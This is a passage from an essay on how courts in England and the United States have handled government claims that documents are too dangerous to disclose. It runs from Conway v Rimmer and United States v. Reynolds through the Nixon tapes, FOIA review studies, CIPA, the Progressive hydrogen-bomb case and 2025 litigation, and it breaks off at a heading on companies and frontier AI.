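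Simon did require the minister to have read the documents and formed his own view of them, and a preference for keeping them private was not enough. He also insisted that the judge, "not the executive", was in control of the trial, but the judge had little control in practice because he had to accept every valid objection. The *Thetis* families eventually lost altogether, and *Forgotten Disaster*, a 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, says the Lords found that no one was liable to the widows.

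Few people thought the decision wrong on its facts, since nobody wanted to publish submarine designs in wartime. But the same rule covered much more routine papers. In 1955 Sir Harold Kent, the Treasury Solicitor, a senior government lawyer, conceded that the law was settled "but the judges do not like it". A year later a judge at Nottinghamshire Assizes called the doctrine "part of the stupidity we have got into these days" when faced with a claim of privilege over a report on an accident at a depot.

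Kent's office had also found that departments often failed to meet the conditions in *Duncan*, usually for practical reasons such as the demands on ministers' time. These failures were awkward because a minister's personal attention was the main safeguard left once judges had stopped deciding for themselves. A committee under Kent considered waiving the privilege whenever that seemed reasonable, but decided against it. According to Arvind and Stirton, the committee feared that a department that released a type of document in one case and withheld it in the next would struggle to explain the difference to a judge.

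The Lords overruled *Duncan* in 1968 in *Conway v Rimmer*. Conway, a probationary constable in Cheshire, was tried for stealing a torch and acquitted. The police dismissed him anyway, and he sued his superintendent for malicious prosecution. He wanted five documents, which the government withheld as a class. The Lords held, as the legal blogger ObiterJ (2019) puts it, that the court and not the minister should balance the competing interests. A judge could now read a disputed document privately before ruling.

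Lord Reid wrote that courts should weigh the public interest in secrecy, as the minister expressed it, against the public interest in the proper administration of justice. His main qualification, quoted in the case summary *Crown Privilege for Documents held by the Police*, was that the minister's view would still prevail if his reasons were of a kind that "judicial experience is not competent to weigh". Judges know a good deal about how witnesses and officials behave, and Reid thought a court was perfectly able to judge whether officials would write less candidly if litigants might one day see their reports. He also thought that some classes of document, such as Cabinet minutes, should stay closed whatever they contained, and that the police should not have to disclose anything useful to organised criminals. On this approach the Admiralty would probably still have won in 1942, because judges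 know very little about submarines.

### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the aircraft crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Six of the nine crew died, along with three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements that the surviving crewmen had given to investigators.

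The Air Force changed its reasons for withholding the accident report as the case went on. It first relied on its own regulations, which kept such reports within the chain of command. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, wrote to him that "it has been determined" that releasing the report would not be in the public interest, without saying who had determined it. Finletter filed a formal claim of privilege, which mentioned a secret mission, only at a rehearing. The Judge Advocate General, a senior Air Force lawyer, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows question the three survivors, who could refresh their memories from their statements and discuss anything unclassified.

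The judge ordered the Air Force to give him the documents so he could check the claim. When it refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages, and the appeals court upheld his ruling. The government could keep its secret if it accepted losing the case, which is close to the choice Amar thinks Marshall gave Jefferson.

### The "reasonable danger" test

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The government had argued that department heads could withhold any document from a court if they thought the public interest required it. The widows had argued that the government gave up any such power when Congress allowed people to sue it. Chief Justice Fred Vinson declined to rule on either argument and relied on the narrower privilege for military secrets, which even the government's critics accepted.

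Vinson wrote that the privilege belongs to the government, and that a private party can neither claim nor waive it. The head of the department that controls the matter must formally claim it "after actual personal consideration". The court must then decide for itself whether the circumstances justify the claim, without forcing disclosure of what the privilege protects. He thought only this last requirement was really difficult.

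Vinson found a model in another ruling from the Burr trial, about a witness who feared incriminating himself. Marshall had held that the court decides whether a direct answer could incriminate the witness. If it could, the witness alone judges what his answer would be, since the court could not check without making him reveal it. Vinson applied a similar compromise to military secrets. A judge should ask whether the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. If they do, the judge should accept the claim without insisting on an examination of the document, "even by the judge alone, in chambers".

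The comparison is imperfect because a witness who confesses to a judge is confessing to an officer of the state that may punish him, whereas a judge can read an accident report in private without revealing it to an enemy. Vinson did not discuss how great the risk was that the judge or his staff would accidentally reveal something.

The more the other side needed the evidence, the more closely a judge should examine the claim of privilege. But "even the most compelling necessity" could not defeat the privilege once the court was satisfied that military secrets were at stake. Vinson doubted that the widows needed the accident report. They had turned down the chance to question the survivors, and since nothing suggested that the electronic equipment had caused the accident, he thought they should have been able to prove the cause without touching on secrets. The report was likely to mention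 the equipment, because the flight's purpose was to test it. The Court upheld the claim on that basis, without reading the report.

Three justices dissented, adopting the appeals court's reasons. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher later wrote a book on the case. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*, he argued that the Court had at least two other valid options: letting the widows keep their damages or having a judge inspect the report. The survivors' testimony was also a weaker substitute for the report than Vinson acknowledged, because a crewman could describe the fire but might not know what investigators later concluded about its cause.

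### Personal consideration in 1807 and 1953

Vinson took the requirement of personal consideration from *Duncan*, but Marshall had imposed a similar one in September 1807. Hay had given reasons for withholding parts of Wilkinson's letter, and Marshall refused to accept them because the decision belonged to Jefferson. Both rules prevent an official from keeping a document secret simply by saying that a superior would want it kept secret. Vinson accepted the judgment of a department head, however, whereas Marshall had required the president's own.

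A proper secrecy claim also had more force in 1953 than under Marshall's rulings. Marshall had suggested that a president's personal refusal might have to give way if the defence showed that a letter was absolutely necessary. Under *Reynolds*, no amount of need could force the disclosure of an established military secret. Vinson quoted the June 1807 opinion in a footnote, including Marshall's remark about "a delicate question", but used an ellipsis to omit the passage in which Marshall said he would be very reluctant to deny essential evidence to a man on trial for his life.

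The omission did not affect the widows, who were not being prosecuted. Vinson acknowledged a separate line of criminal cases in which the government could claim a privilege "only at the price of letting the defendant go free". He explained that the government could not in good conscience prosecute someone while withholding material that might help him. He said this reasoning did not apply in a civil suit, where the government was a defendant on terms it had agreed to.

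Requiring a senior official to read the file makes it harder to claim privilege out of habit, but it does less to prevent self-interested claims. Finletter, for example, claimed privilege over a report on whether his own service had caused nine deaths.

### The report, fifty years later

After the Supreme Court's decision, the widows settled for 75 per cent of the damages the trial judge had awarded. The accident report remained secret until the government declassified a collection of Air Force crash records. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father Albert Palya was one of the observers killed in the crash, learned online that the records had been released and ordered them.

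The families then sued to undo the settlement, alleging that the Air Force had deceived the courts. In their complaint, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, they said the documents contained no secrets, only "admissions of negligence". The government replied that papers that look trivial today might have been sensitive half a century earlier.

The report did include some details about the mission. It named the 3150th Electronics Squadron as the unit running the project and said the tests needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. These facts might have interested a Soviet intelligence officer in 1948, but they do not explain how the secret equipment worked.

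In *Herring v. United States*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to reopen the case. Aldisert (2005), writing for the court, said the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court itself, and that the fraud had actually deceived the court. Because the families were accusing Air Force officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements had no truthful interpretation.

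The families could not show that Finletter's secrecy claim was false. He had written that the aircraft carried confidential equipment on a confidential mission, and that it would be harmful to disclose "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families read "its" as referring to the equipment. Aldisert thought it more natural to read it as referring to the aeroplane, as the widows' own lawyers had in the 1950s. On that reading, the claim was not false, because it covered the workings of the B-29, which the accident report did discuss.

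This is a sound reason for rejecting an accusation of perjury, but it does not help justify the decision in *Reynolds*. Vinson upheld the privilege because the report would probably mention the electronic equipment. He also thought the widows could prove their case without any secrets, because the equipment had nothing to do with the crash. If the secret included how the bomber itself worked, it probably covered much of what the widows needed to prove about the engine fire.

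Aldisert never had to decide whether the report had been dangerous in 1948. He said that if he had, the government would have deserved some deference, because nobody could now be certain which small facts would have interested a spy. A judge who read the report in 1950 would also have had trouble with that question, but could at least have compared the report with the claim, checked how much of it concerned the cause of the fire, and considered whether the Air Force could release that part with references to the squadron and the mission removed.

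### Nixon's tapes and the grand jury

President Nixon's dispute with the courts was mostly not about military secrets. In 1973 a federal grand jury was investigating the Watergate break-in of June 1972 and its cover-up. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor, subpoenaed Nixon's recordings of nine conversations with his advisers. Nixon refused, and Judge John Sirica ordered him to hand over the tapes for the judge to inspect privately. Both sides objected to the order, Nixon because he claimed the decision was his alone and Cox because he wanted the tapes to go straight to the grand jury.

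The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, first suggested a compromise in which Nixon or his delegate would review the tapes with Nixon's lawyer and Cox, and the court would rule only on what they could not agree about. The talks failed within a week. Hay had made a similar offer to three of Burr's lawyers, which also failed.

In *Nixon v. Sirica* (1973), a majority of the D.C. Circuit then upheld Sirica's order with some changes. It relied heavily on *Burr*, drawing on the June ruling for the principle that a president is subject to subpoena. It read the September ruling as requiring a court to respect a president's reasons for secrecy, although "the ultimate decision remained with the court".

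That reading is defensible, but the main text of the opinion leaves out Marshall's statement that the president "is himself the judge" of the reasons for and against disclosure. The majority took almost the opposite position, saying that executive secrecy deserved great weight but that this was no argument for "making the Executive the judge of its own privilege".

The judges agreed that a president's conversations were presumptively privileged, but thought Cox had shown an exceptional need for these. He could show it because Nixon had allowed his aides to testify about Watergate and they had contradicted each other. John Dean, for example, told a Senate committee that Nixon had congratulated him in September 1972 on his handling of the affair. H. R. Haldeman, who had also been in the room, denied it. The tape would show which of them was wrong, and perhaps lying. Burr had wanted Wilkinson's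 letter for much the same purpose, but he could only guess at what it said, whereas witnesses had testified publicly under oath about the conversations Cox wanted.

Nixon's lawyers argued that the relevant parts of the tapes could not be separated from other matters. The court replied that someone would have to listen to the tapes to find out, and it set out a procedure. Nixon would first divide the material into segments and list his reasons for withholding each one. The court based this step partly on its own earlier decision in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, and lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index. After a hearing in chambers, Sirica would listen to whatever remained in dispute. If he needed help judging its relevance, he could let Cox listen too. He could then uphold the claim, release all or part of a recording, or prepare a statement of the relevant portions for the grand jury.

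The procedure was different for material on national defence and foreign relations. Nixon could withhold it and ask Sirica to reconsider whether he needed to inspect it. Cox could read Nixon's explanation and respond in chambers, so even a dispute over inspection would not be entirely one-sided.

Two judges dissented on the main question. One, Judge MacKinnon, would have given confidential presidential communications an absolute privilege, partly because presidents had been refusing demands from Congress since 1796.

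### The Supreme Court's decision in 1974

In March 1974 the grand jury indicted seven people, including former White House officials, and named Nixon as an unindicted co-conspirator. Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, obtained a trial subpoena for recordings and papers from specific meetings. Nixon published edited transcripts of 43 conversations and refused to produce the rest. Marshall had accepted Jefferson's editing, but the trial court ordered Nixon to deliver the originals to the judge, with an index and analysis.

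In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the order for Nixon to produce White House tapes and documents. Nixon's lawyers had argued that the dispute was between two officials of the executive branch, and that a president could decide what evidence the government used in its own prosecutions. But the attorney general had issued a regulation that gave special prosecutor Leon Jaworski control of the case and the power to contest claims of executive privilege. The regulation bound the executive branch while it remained in force, so Nixon, unlike Jefferson, could not end the dispute by dropping the prosecution.

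Chief Justice Warren Burger cited *Burr* on several points. He agreed with Marshall that a court should not proceed against a president as it would "against an ordinary individual", and took this to require great respect for presidential papers, without putting the president above the law. He also required the prosecutor, Jaworski, to show that the material was "essential to the justice of the [pending criminal] case" before a judge could inspect the tapes, a test Marshall had devised for a defendant in September 1807.

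Jaworski had not heard the tapes, but he met the test with other evidence. White House logs showed the time, place and participants of each conversation, and he had sworn accounts of many of the conversations from people who were there. The justices thought this made it sufficiently likely that the tapes contained relevant and admissible evidence.

Nixon relied on the general need for confidentiality, arguing that advisers would speak less freely if others might hear them. Burger accepted that the need was real and that the Constitution protected it. But he doubted that advisers would hold back because of the slight chance that a criminal case would require their words, and he thought a trial without the evidence might fail completely. He therefore held that a general interest in confidentiality had to yield to a "demonstrated, specific need for evidence" in a criminal trial. Lord Reid had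 been similarly unimpressed by arguments about candour six years earlier.

Private inspection allowed the U.S. Supreme Court to enforce the subpoena without exposing everything on the tapes. The trial judge would select the relevant and admissible statements and return the rest under seal. Nobody else was to hear any of the material before he released it to Jaworski. Burger doubted that this inspection would do much damage to presidential confidentiality. The White House announced within eight hours of the ruling that it would comply, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *United States v. Nixon*.

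In *United States v. Nixon*, Chief Justice Burger wrote that his reasoning assumed there was no claim "to protect military, diplomatic, or sensitive national security secrets", subjects on which courts had traditionally shown presidents "the utmost deference". He quoted Vinson's statement in *Reynolds* that a judge should sometimes not examine the evidence even in private, and a passage from a 1948 decision calling it intolerable for courts to overturn foreign-policy decisions without seeing the secret intelligence behind them. In footnotes, he added that the Court was not deciding about state secrets, evidence in civil cases or demands from Congress. He also noted that the trial judge, once he had the tapes, might have to remove passages on *Reynolds* grounds and could ask lawyers from both sides to help.

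### The rule in 1974

After these decisions, American judges decided whether a claim of executive secrecy was valid, but how closely they examined the claim depended on the kind of secret. If a president claimed only that his conversations should be confidential, a prosecutor had to overcome a presumption in the president's favour by showing a specific need for identified evidence in a criminal case. The judge would then read or listen to the material and decide what to release.

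To withhold a military secret, the government needed a formal claim from a department head who had personally considered the matter. The judge then asked whether the circumstances showed a reasonable danger from disclosure, and if they did, could uphold the claim without reading the document. A strong need for the evidence justified closer scrutiny, possibly including a private reading, but could not justify disclosing a secret that the judge accepted as real. The government's description of the danger mattered a great deal in practice, because in a case like *Reynolds* it supplied most of the circumstances on which the judge relied.

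Courts had by then answered Marshall's "delicate question" of what to do with a paper that is both dangerous and essential. In a criminal case, the government had to disclose the paper or give up the prosecution, while in a civil case the plaintiff had to go without it. Neither rule gave private companies a privilege, since under *Reynolds* only the government could claim that a document was too dangerous for a court to see.

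## Private review by judges since 1974 and its record

Marshall never read the disputed parts of Wilkinson's letter, and the Supreme Court decided *Reynolds* without reading the accident report. Congress has since written private inspection by judges into two statutes, one for requests for government records and one for criminal trials that involve secrets. Judges have used these powers for about half a century, which gives some evidence of how they behave when an official says a document is too dangerous to disclose.

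### Requests for government records

The Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first covers information the executive has classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue. The judge then reviews the refusal afresh (*de novo*), and the agency must justify it.

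In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), members of Congress had asked for a report about nuclear weapons testing in Alaska. The Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not let a judge inspect classified documents privately, even to separate out their "non-secret components". According to Perlin's *Defense and Deference* (2020), the government then had only to swear that it had classified the material properly. That sworn statement settled the matter, much as a minister's certificate had in England until 1968.

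Congress overruled *Mink* a year later, after Watergate had made executive secrecy unpopular. The 1974 amendment told judges to decide afresh in classified cases too and let them read any disputed record in private. President Ford vetoed the bill. According to *Executive Privilege and the Freedom of Information Act*, he objected mainly that the executive would have to prove that classifying a document was more reasonable than releasing it. Schulhofer's *Access to National Security Information under the US Freedom of Information Act* recounts that Ford would have accepted a rule that judges uphold any classification with a reasonable basis, but Congress overrode his veto. However, the committee that settled the final text wrote that it expected judges to give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn account of why it had classified a record, and judges have relied on that phrase ever since.

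A requester normally has to appeal within the agency before suing. In court, the agency files sworn declarations and a Vaughn index, which names the exemption claimed for each withheld record. The D.C. Circuit devised the index in 1973 because only the agency knew what the documents said, so requesters had nothing specific to argue against and judges had to work through the files without help. For classified records, the agency must also show that an authorised official classified the material, that it falls into a listed category such as weapons systems or intelligence methods, and that the official can identify or describe the damage disclosure could cause.

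The requester usually argues that these filings are too vague. The judge can accept them, order the agency to explain its position in more detail, or read the documents. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

On paper, this is much better for the person seeking the document than the procedure in *Reynolds*. The requester does not have to show any need for the document, and nothing discourages the judge from looking at it. But a successful requester gets only the document, not damages.

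### How closely judges look

In the decade after the amendment, judges often read the files. Schulhofer cites a 1981 case involving 340 classified documents. Courts could also be demanding about an agency's explanations. In *Allen v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that two CIA affidavits had failed to show that the exemptions applied.

Many courts then adopted a presumption against private inspection. They ruled for the agency without reading the documents if its affidavit was reasonably detailed, nothing in the record contradicted it, and there was no sign of bad faith. Eventually the agency's explanation only had to be "logical" or "plausible". A requester who has not seen a document can seldom contradict an official's account of it, so Schulhofer thinks this standard nearly restored *Mink*.

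Two other doctrines strengthen the agency's position. Under the mosaic theory, an agency can withhold a fact that is harmless by itself if an enemy might combine it with others. When a requester asked what the CIA had paid in legal fees, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the figure was not obviously dangerous but let the agency withhold it because it might help someone identify a covert transaction. An agency can also give a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that any records exist. If the court accepts that response, the judge has no documents to inspect.

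The mosaic theory is sometimes true. Intelligence officers piece together small facts, and a judge who sees one file cannot know what an adversary already knows. But the argument can be made about almost any document, and a judge has no obvious way to test it.

### What the studies found

Requesters rarely win these cases. *[Dis-]Informing the People's Discretion* (Mart and Ginsburg, 2014) studied national-security decisions by the federal trial court in Washington and by the appeals courts. According to Perlin's account of the results, requesters won a full or partial victory in 6 of 163 trial-court decisions between 1974 and 2012, or 3.7 per cent. The identity of the parties predicted disclosure better than anything else Mart and Ginsburg examined. They also found that panels of the D.C. Circuit with a Republican majority had never ordered disclosure.

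In the interview University of Chicago Law School's *Tom Ginsburg on "[Dis-]informing the People's Discretion*, Ginsburg suggested that judges may be subject to a "secrecy heuristic", a tendency to think a document more accurate because it is classified. He said many of the disputes were over trivial material.

Perlin studied whether judges were checking the government's explanations or merely accepting them. She collected 106 rulings from after December 2009, including every suitable case she found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. She graded the agency's declarations and index without looking at the outcome, and asked ten Yale students to grade a sample as a check. She gave the lowest grade to filings that did little more than repeat standard phrases. If the agency had also given the judge a classified declaration, she assumed the declaration was good and gave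 the highest grade.

| Agency's explanation | Rulings | Upheld | Undecided or sent back | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly inadequate | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | 44 | 33 (75%) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly adequate | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Perlin found no statistically significant connection between the quality of an explanation and the result, and concluded that most courts were rubber-stamping. The first row of the table is her best evidence, because the judges in those cases had no classified declaration to make up for a poor public one. The lack of a significant connection is weaker evidence, because agencies lost only five of the 106 rulings, and with so few losses a real effect could easily go undetected. Some of the rulings also came from the same lawsuit, so they were not independent.

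Judges inspected the documents in only a small share of Perlin's cases, and inspection did not significantly change the outcome. That does not prove inspection is useless, because judges choose when to inspect, and the cases they choose probably differ from the others.

Other research suggests that judges' caution about national security only partly explains their deference. Paul Verkuil, whose work Perlin discusses, expected courts reviewing agency decisions afresh to uphold them 40 to 50 per cent of the time. In freedom of information cases, courts upheld agencies 90 per cent of the time, or 89 per cent excluding classified cases. For agency decisions in general, David Zaring found a rate between 60 and 70 per cent. Judges seem to defer in nearly all disputes over withheld records, including those that don't involve national security.

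Margaret Kwoka, another scholar Perlin cites, blames the special procedures courts have developed for these cases. In her view, the Vaughn index has become so formulaic that the parties argue about whether it is detailed enough instead of whether the exemption applies. Judges have also used it as a reason to deny requesters discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence available in other civil suits.

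All these figures describe a small and unusual group of disputes. In the 2017 fiscal year, agencies received 818,271 requests, and requesters filed 651 lawsuits. When an agency concedes a weak case early, there is no ruling to count, and Perlin excluded cases in which the government voluntarily released more records. She argues that agencies seldom concede, and estimates that the NSA does so for about 0.2 per cent of its national-security withholdings and the CIA for about 0.7 per cent. But she calculated these rates by multiplying the share of refusals that were appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded, so they would be tiny even if most appeals succeeded. The FBI's rate was close to zero because nobody had filed an appeal in five years.

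Schulhofer argues that counting court orders misses much of the Act's effect. A lawsuit prompts the agency to review its own classification decisions, and the agency often releases documents in a settlement. Lawsuits about the abuse of detainees overseas produced more than 100,000 pages of classified material. An official who knows a judge might read a document may also be more careful about what he swears to. Officials have less reason to worry, though, if judges almost never read the documents.

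None of the studies establishes how often the judges were wrong. Agencies win 96 per cent of cases, but it seems unlikely that 96 per cent of their claims are justified, since Schulhofer reports that most assessments find roughly nine-tenths of classified material does not need to be classified. The documents people sue over may be more sensitive than the average classified file, though, and only someone who had read them could tell.

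### Cases in which someone read the file

In 1981 the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of its failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a special master appointed to help the court reviewed a sample and questioned several of the withholdings. The department looked again and released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. As Perlin points out, neither the department's declarations nor its Vaughn index had revealed what these records were, so a judge relying on the index would not have known that the department was withholding a published news story.

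Judges sometimes find such mistakes themselves. In 2012 a woman without a lawyer was seeking FBI records about her dead father. Judge Michael Telesca read the withheld passages privately and ordered the release of some. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FBI had been claiming the national-security exemption for information that was unclassified or that it had already declassified.

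These were failures of record-keeping, which a careful reader can spot without being an expert on intelligence. Judges do worse when they disagree with an agency about the danger itself. In another case from 2012, a trial judge told the government to disclose passages from two legal memoranda or replace some of the wording with a neutral phrase he had written. According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court read the memoranda in private, decided that the government had classified the passages properly, and reversed him. The department's *History of Exemption 1 Disclosure Orders* (1995) notes that appeals courts often overturned orders to release classified records.

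### Secrets in criminal trials

Former intelligence officers facing prosecution could threaten to reveal secrets in their defence to pressure the government into dropping the charges, a tactic known as graymail. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 addresses this by letting a judge decide before trial which classified information the defence can use.

While handing over evidence, the prosecution can ask the judge to let it delete classified passages or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. It can make this request *ex parte*, so the defence may never learn what the original contained.

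A defendant who expects to disclose classified information must notify the court and the prosecution in writing before trial. If the prosecution objects, the judge holds a hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. The hearing is private if the attorney general certifies that a public one might reveal secrets, but the defence still takes part.

If the judge finds that the defence may use the information, the government can propose a substitution at this stage too. The judge must accept it if it would give the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original. A defendant who wants to show that he was meeting a source abroad, for example, might be able to do so just as well with a statement that leaves out the source's name.

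If the judge rejects the government's proposed substitution, the attorney general can still block disclosure by filing an affidavit objecting to it. The judge must then forbid the defendant to reveal the information and ordinarily has to dismiss the indictment. If dismissing the whole indictment would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can instead dismiss particular charges, decide a disputed issue against the government, or exclude a witness's testimony. The prosecution can appeal before any penalty takes effect, and it can avoid the penalty by withdrawing its objection.

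Prosecutors sometimes lose a case because the government refuses to disclose classified information. Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, was charged with lying to investigators about secret support for rebels in Nicaragua. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed certain classified information for his defence and that the government's substitutes were inadequate. The attorney general refused to allow disclosure, and in 1989 the judge dismissed the case.

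Marshall's order in September 1807 gave the government a similar choice between producing the letter and having the trial postponed. The main difference is that a postponement, unlike a dismissal, leaves the charge pending. A modern judge can also impose lesser penalties. One of them, deciding a disputed issue against the government, resembles the assumption about the missing passages that Marshall allowed Burr later that month.

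Neither procedure requires the judge to determine how dangerous the secret is. Under the 1980 Act, judges generally accept that the information is properly classified and focus on whether the defendant needs it and whether a substitute would be fair. Those are ordinary questions for a trial judge, although the judge must read the original to assess a substitute.

The Act also provides some evidence about whether courts can keep secrets. Schulhofer found no recorded leak of classified material from cases under it, though he acknowledged that prosecutors can avoid the risk by not bringing cases that involve their most sensitive information. Freedom of information cases are a better test because the requester chooses the subject, and he found no recorded leak from judges' review in those cases either. Later experience therefore gives little support to Vinson's worry in 1953 about showing a document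 even to a judge alone, though courts might have a worse record if foreign spies had more reason to break into their files.

### State secrets in civil cases

No equivalent statute covers most civil lawsuits, in which the government still relies on the privilege the Supreme Court recognised in *Reynolds*. Trenga's *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (2018) reports 6 published opinions on the privilege between 1954 and 1973, 65 between 1973 and 2001, and 26 from 2002 to June 2008.

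Scholars disagree about whether the government used the privilege more after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Robert Chesney compiled a table of all the published opinions from *Reynolds* to the end of 2006 and supplied it to a court (Chesney 2007). According to the Federation of American Scientists, he concluded that the Bush administration had used the privilege in much the same way as its predecessors. Laura Donohue counted more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009 in which the government claimed it, according to the Federation's *Law Review Papers on the State Secrets Privilege* (2010). Donohue counted claims, while Chesney's table covers only published opinions and so misses claims that produced none, as may happen when a case is settled or dismissed without explanation.

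Trenga, a federal judge, interviewed 31 others. They differed widely in how hard they would press the government. Judges with more experience, particularly of national-security cases, were more willing to examine the basis for a secrecy claim, and judges' opinions of how secretive agencies habitually are also seemed to matter. Trenga concluded from the case law that judges may in practice inquire as much or as little as they think appropriate, so the outcome may depend heavily on which judge gets the case. But the judges were describing their approach, and their actual rulings might differ.

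A judge who does look usually hears only from the government. In *Doe v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2009), the plaintiffs already knew some of the information that the government called a state secret and wanted to use it to contest the secrecy claim. The appeals court held that they had no right to do so, and that the trial judge was permitted, and perhaps required, to review the claim *ex parte*. A plaintiff can also lose because of evidence he never sees. In a 1984 case that Trenga describes, a rejected applicant sued the FBI. The judges read a secret affidavit supporting the FBI's reason for rejecting him and decided that it would be a "mockery of justice" to let his suit continue.

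### The hydrogen bomb article

Most of these disputes are about intelligence or diplomacy, but *United States v. Progressive* (1979) is closer to a dispute over dangerous technical knowledge. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, relying on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who discovers it.

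In United States v. Progressive (1979), Judge Robert Warren had far more help than most judges in secrecy cases. He read Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, and scientists on both sides submitted sworn statements, many of which were filed in private. The Progressive's lawyers obtained clearances to read the secret filings but could not discuss them with Morland or his editors. Burr's lawyers had refused a similar arrangement in 1807.

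Government witnesses said the article revealed design concepts that no public source had brought together, while scientists supporting the magazine said a competent physicist could work them out. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and in March 1979 he prohibited its publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

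Detailed government reports on thermonuclear weapons soon turned out to have been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept his order in place. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that covered much of the same material. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

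Warren's reasoning is understandable, but it favours secrecy almost automatically once the imagined harm is large enough. He weighed the size of the possible disaster much more carefully than the chance that this particular article would contribute to it. That chance depended largely on how much was already public, which a court can investigate without understanding the physics. Warren had scientists on both sides to argue about it, which a judge reading alone would not. The case also concerned publication to the whole world, and a smaller audience might have changed his calculation.

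### When only one side speaks

The best-documented example of what can go wrong in one-sided proceedings comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges decide whether the government may secretly monitor people it suspects of working for foreign powers, and they usually hear only from the government. In 2016 and 2017, four judges approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign.

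The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed those applications in December 2019 and found 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had previously given another government agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It had also left out statements by a key source that undermined earlier reports. An FBI lawyer who had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

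The judges could not have discovered most of this by reading the applications more carefully, because the applications omitted the important facts. The inspector general found them by comparing the applications with the FBI's files and interviewing the people involved. In 2020 his office checked 25 applications from other cases against their supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in every application. The department later concluded that only a few of these problems were material, so the Page applications may have been unusually bad.

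A judge deciding whether to release a document at least has the document, but the explanation of why releasing it would be dangerous still comes from the party that wants to keep it secret. That party can leave things out in the same way. Judges have caught the government doing this in state secrets cases too. In *Horn v. Huddle* (2009), according to Trenga, a judge refused to give the government much deference because it had already misrepresented matters relating to its claim.

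### The Supreme Court in 2022 and the deportation flights

The Supreme Court returned to state secrets in two cases in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison, for use in a criminal investigation in Poland. The prison was widely known to have been in Poland. The government would let the contractors discuss much of his treatment but not where it had happened.

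The Court accepted the government's claim. Justice Breyer reasoned that confirmation by people who had worked for the CIA would be close to confirmation by the agency itself, and that foreign intelligence services might stop cooperating if they thought the CIA would not keep its promises. He also thought that the prisoner had little need for official confirmation of the location. A fact that is widely believed can therefore be a state secret, because official confirmation can do harm that rumour does not.

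Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor. Like Marshall in June 1807, he compared presidents with kings, writing that the Constitution "did not create a President in the King's image" (quoted by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law). He thought a judge could have examined the evidence privately and separated what was really secret from the rest.

The second case, *FBI v. Fazaga*, concerned Muslim men in California who said that the FBI had sent an informant to spy on their mosques. A 1978 statute requires judges to review surveillance material privately when someone challenges its legality and the attorney general swears that disclosure would harm national security. The appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The *Amicus Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue*, filed with the Supreme Court, argued that courts had rarely found it necessary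 to dismiss cases over state secrets since the statute was passed. The justices ruled unanimously that the statute had not displaced the privilege, but did not decide whether the privilege required dismissing the men's claims. Congress can therefore set up private review for a particular kind of secret without stopping the government from also claiming the older privilege.

The government went further in *J.G.G. v. Trump* in 2025. In March, Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to stop deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, but planes carrying some of them continued to El Salvador. To find out whether officials had disobeyed him, he asked when the flights had taken off and landed and how many people were aboard, and he offered to receive the answers privately. The administration claimed the state secrets privilege and refused to answer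 even privately. Much about the flights was already public, including video of the men arriving that El Salvador's president had posted.

The Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order in April because the men should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. It did not consider the privilege. Boasberg, who still had not obtained the withheld details, then found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt, and the government appealed.

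## Companies with dangerous information before frontier AI

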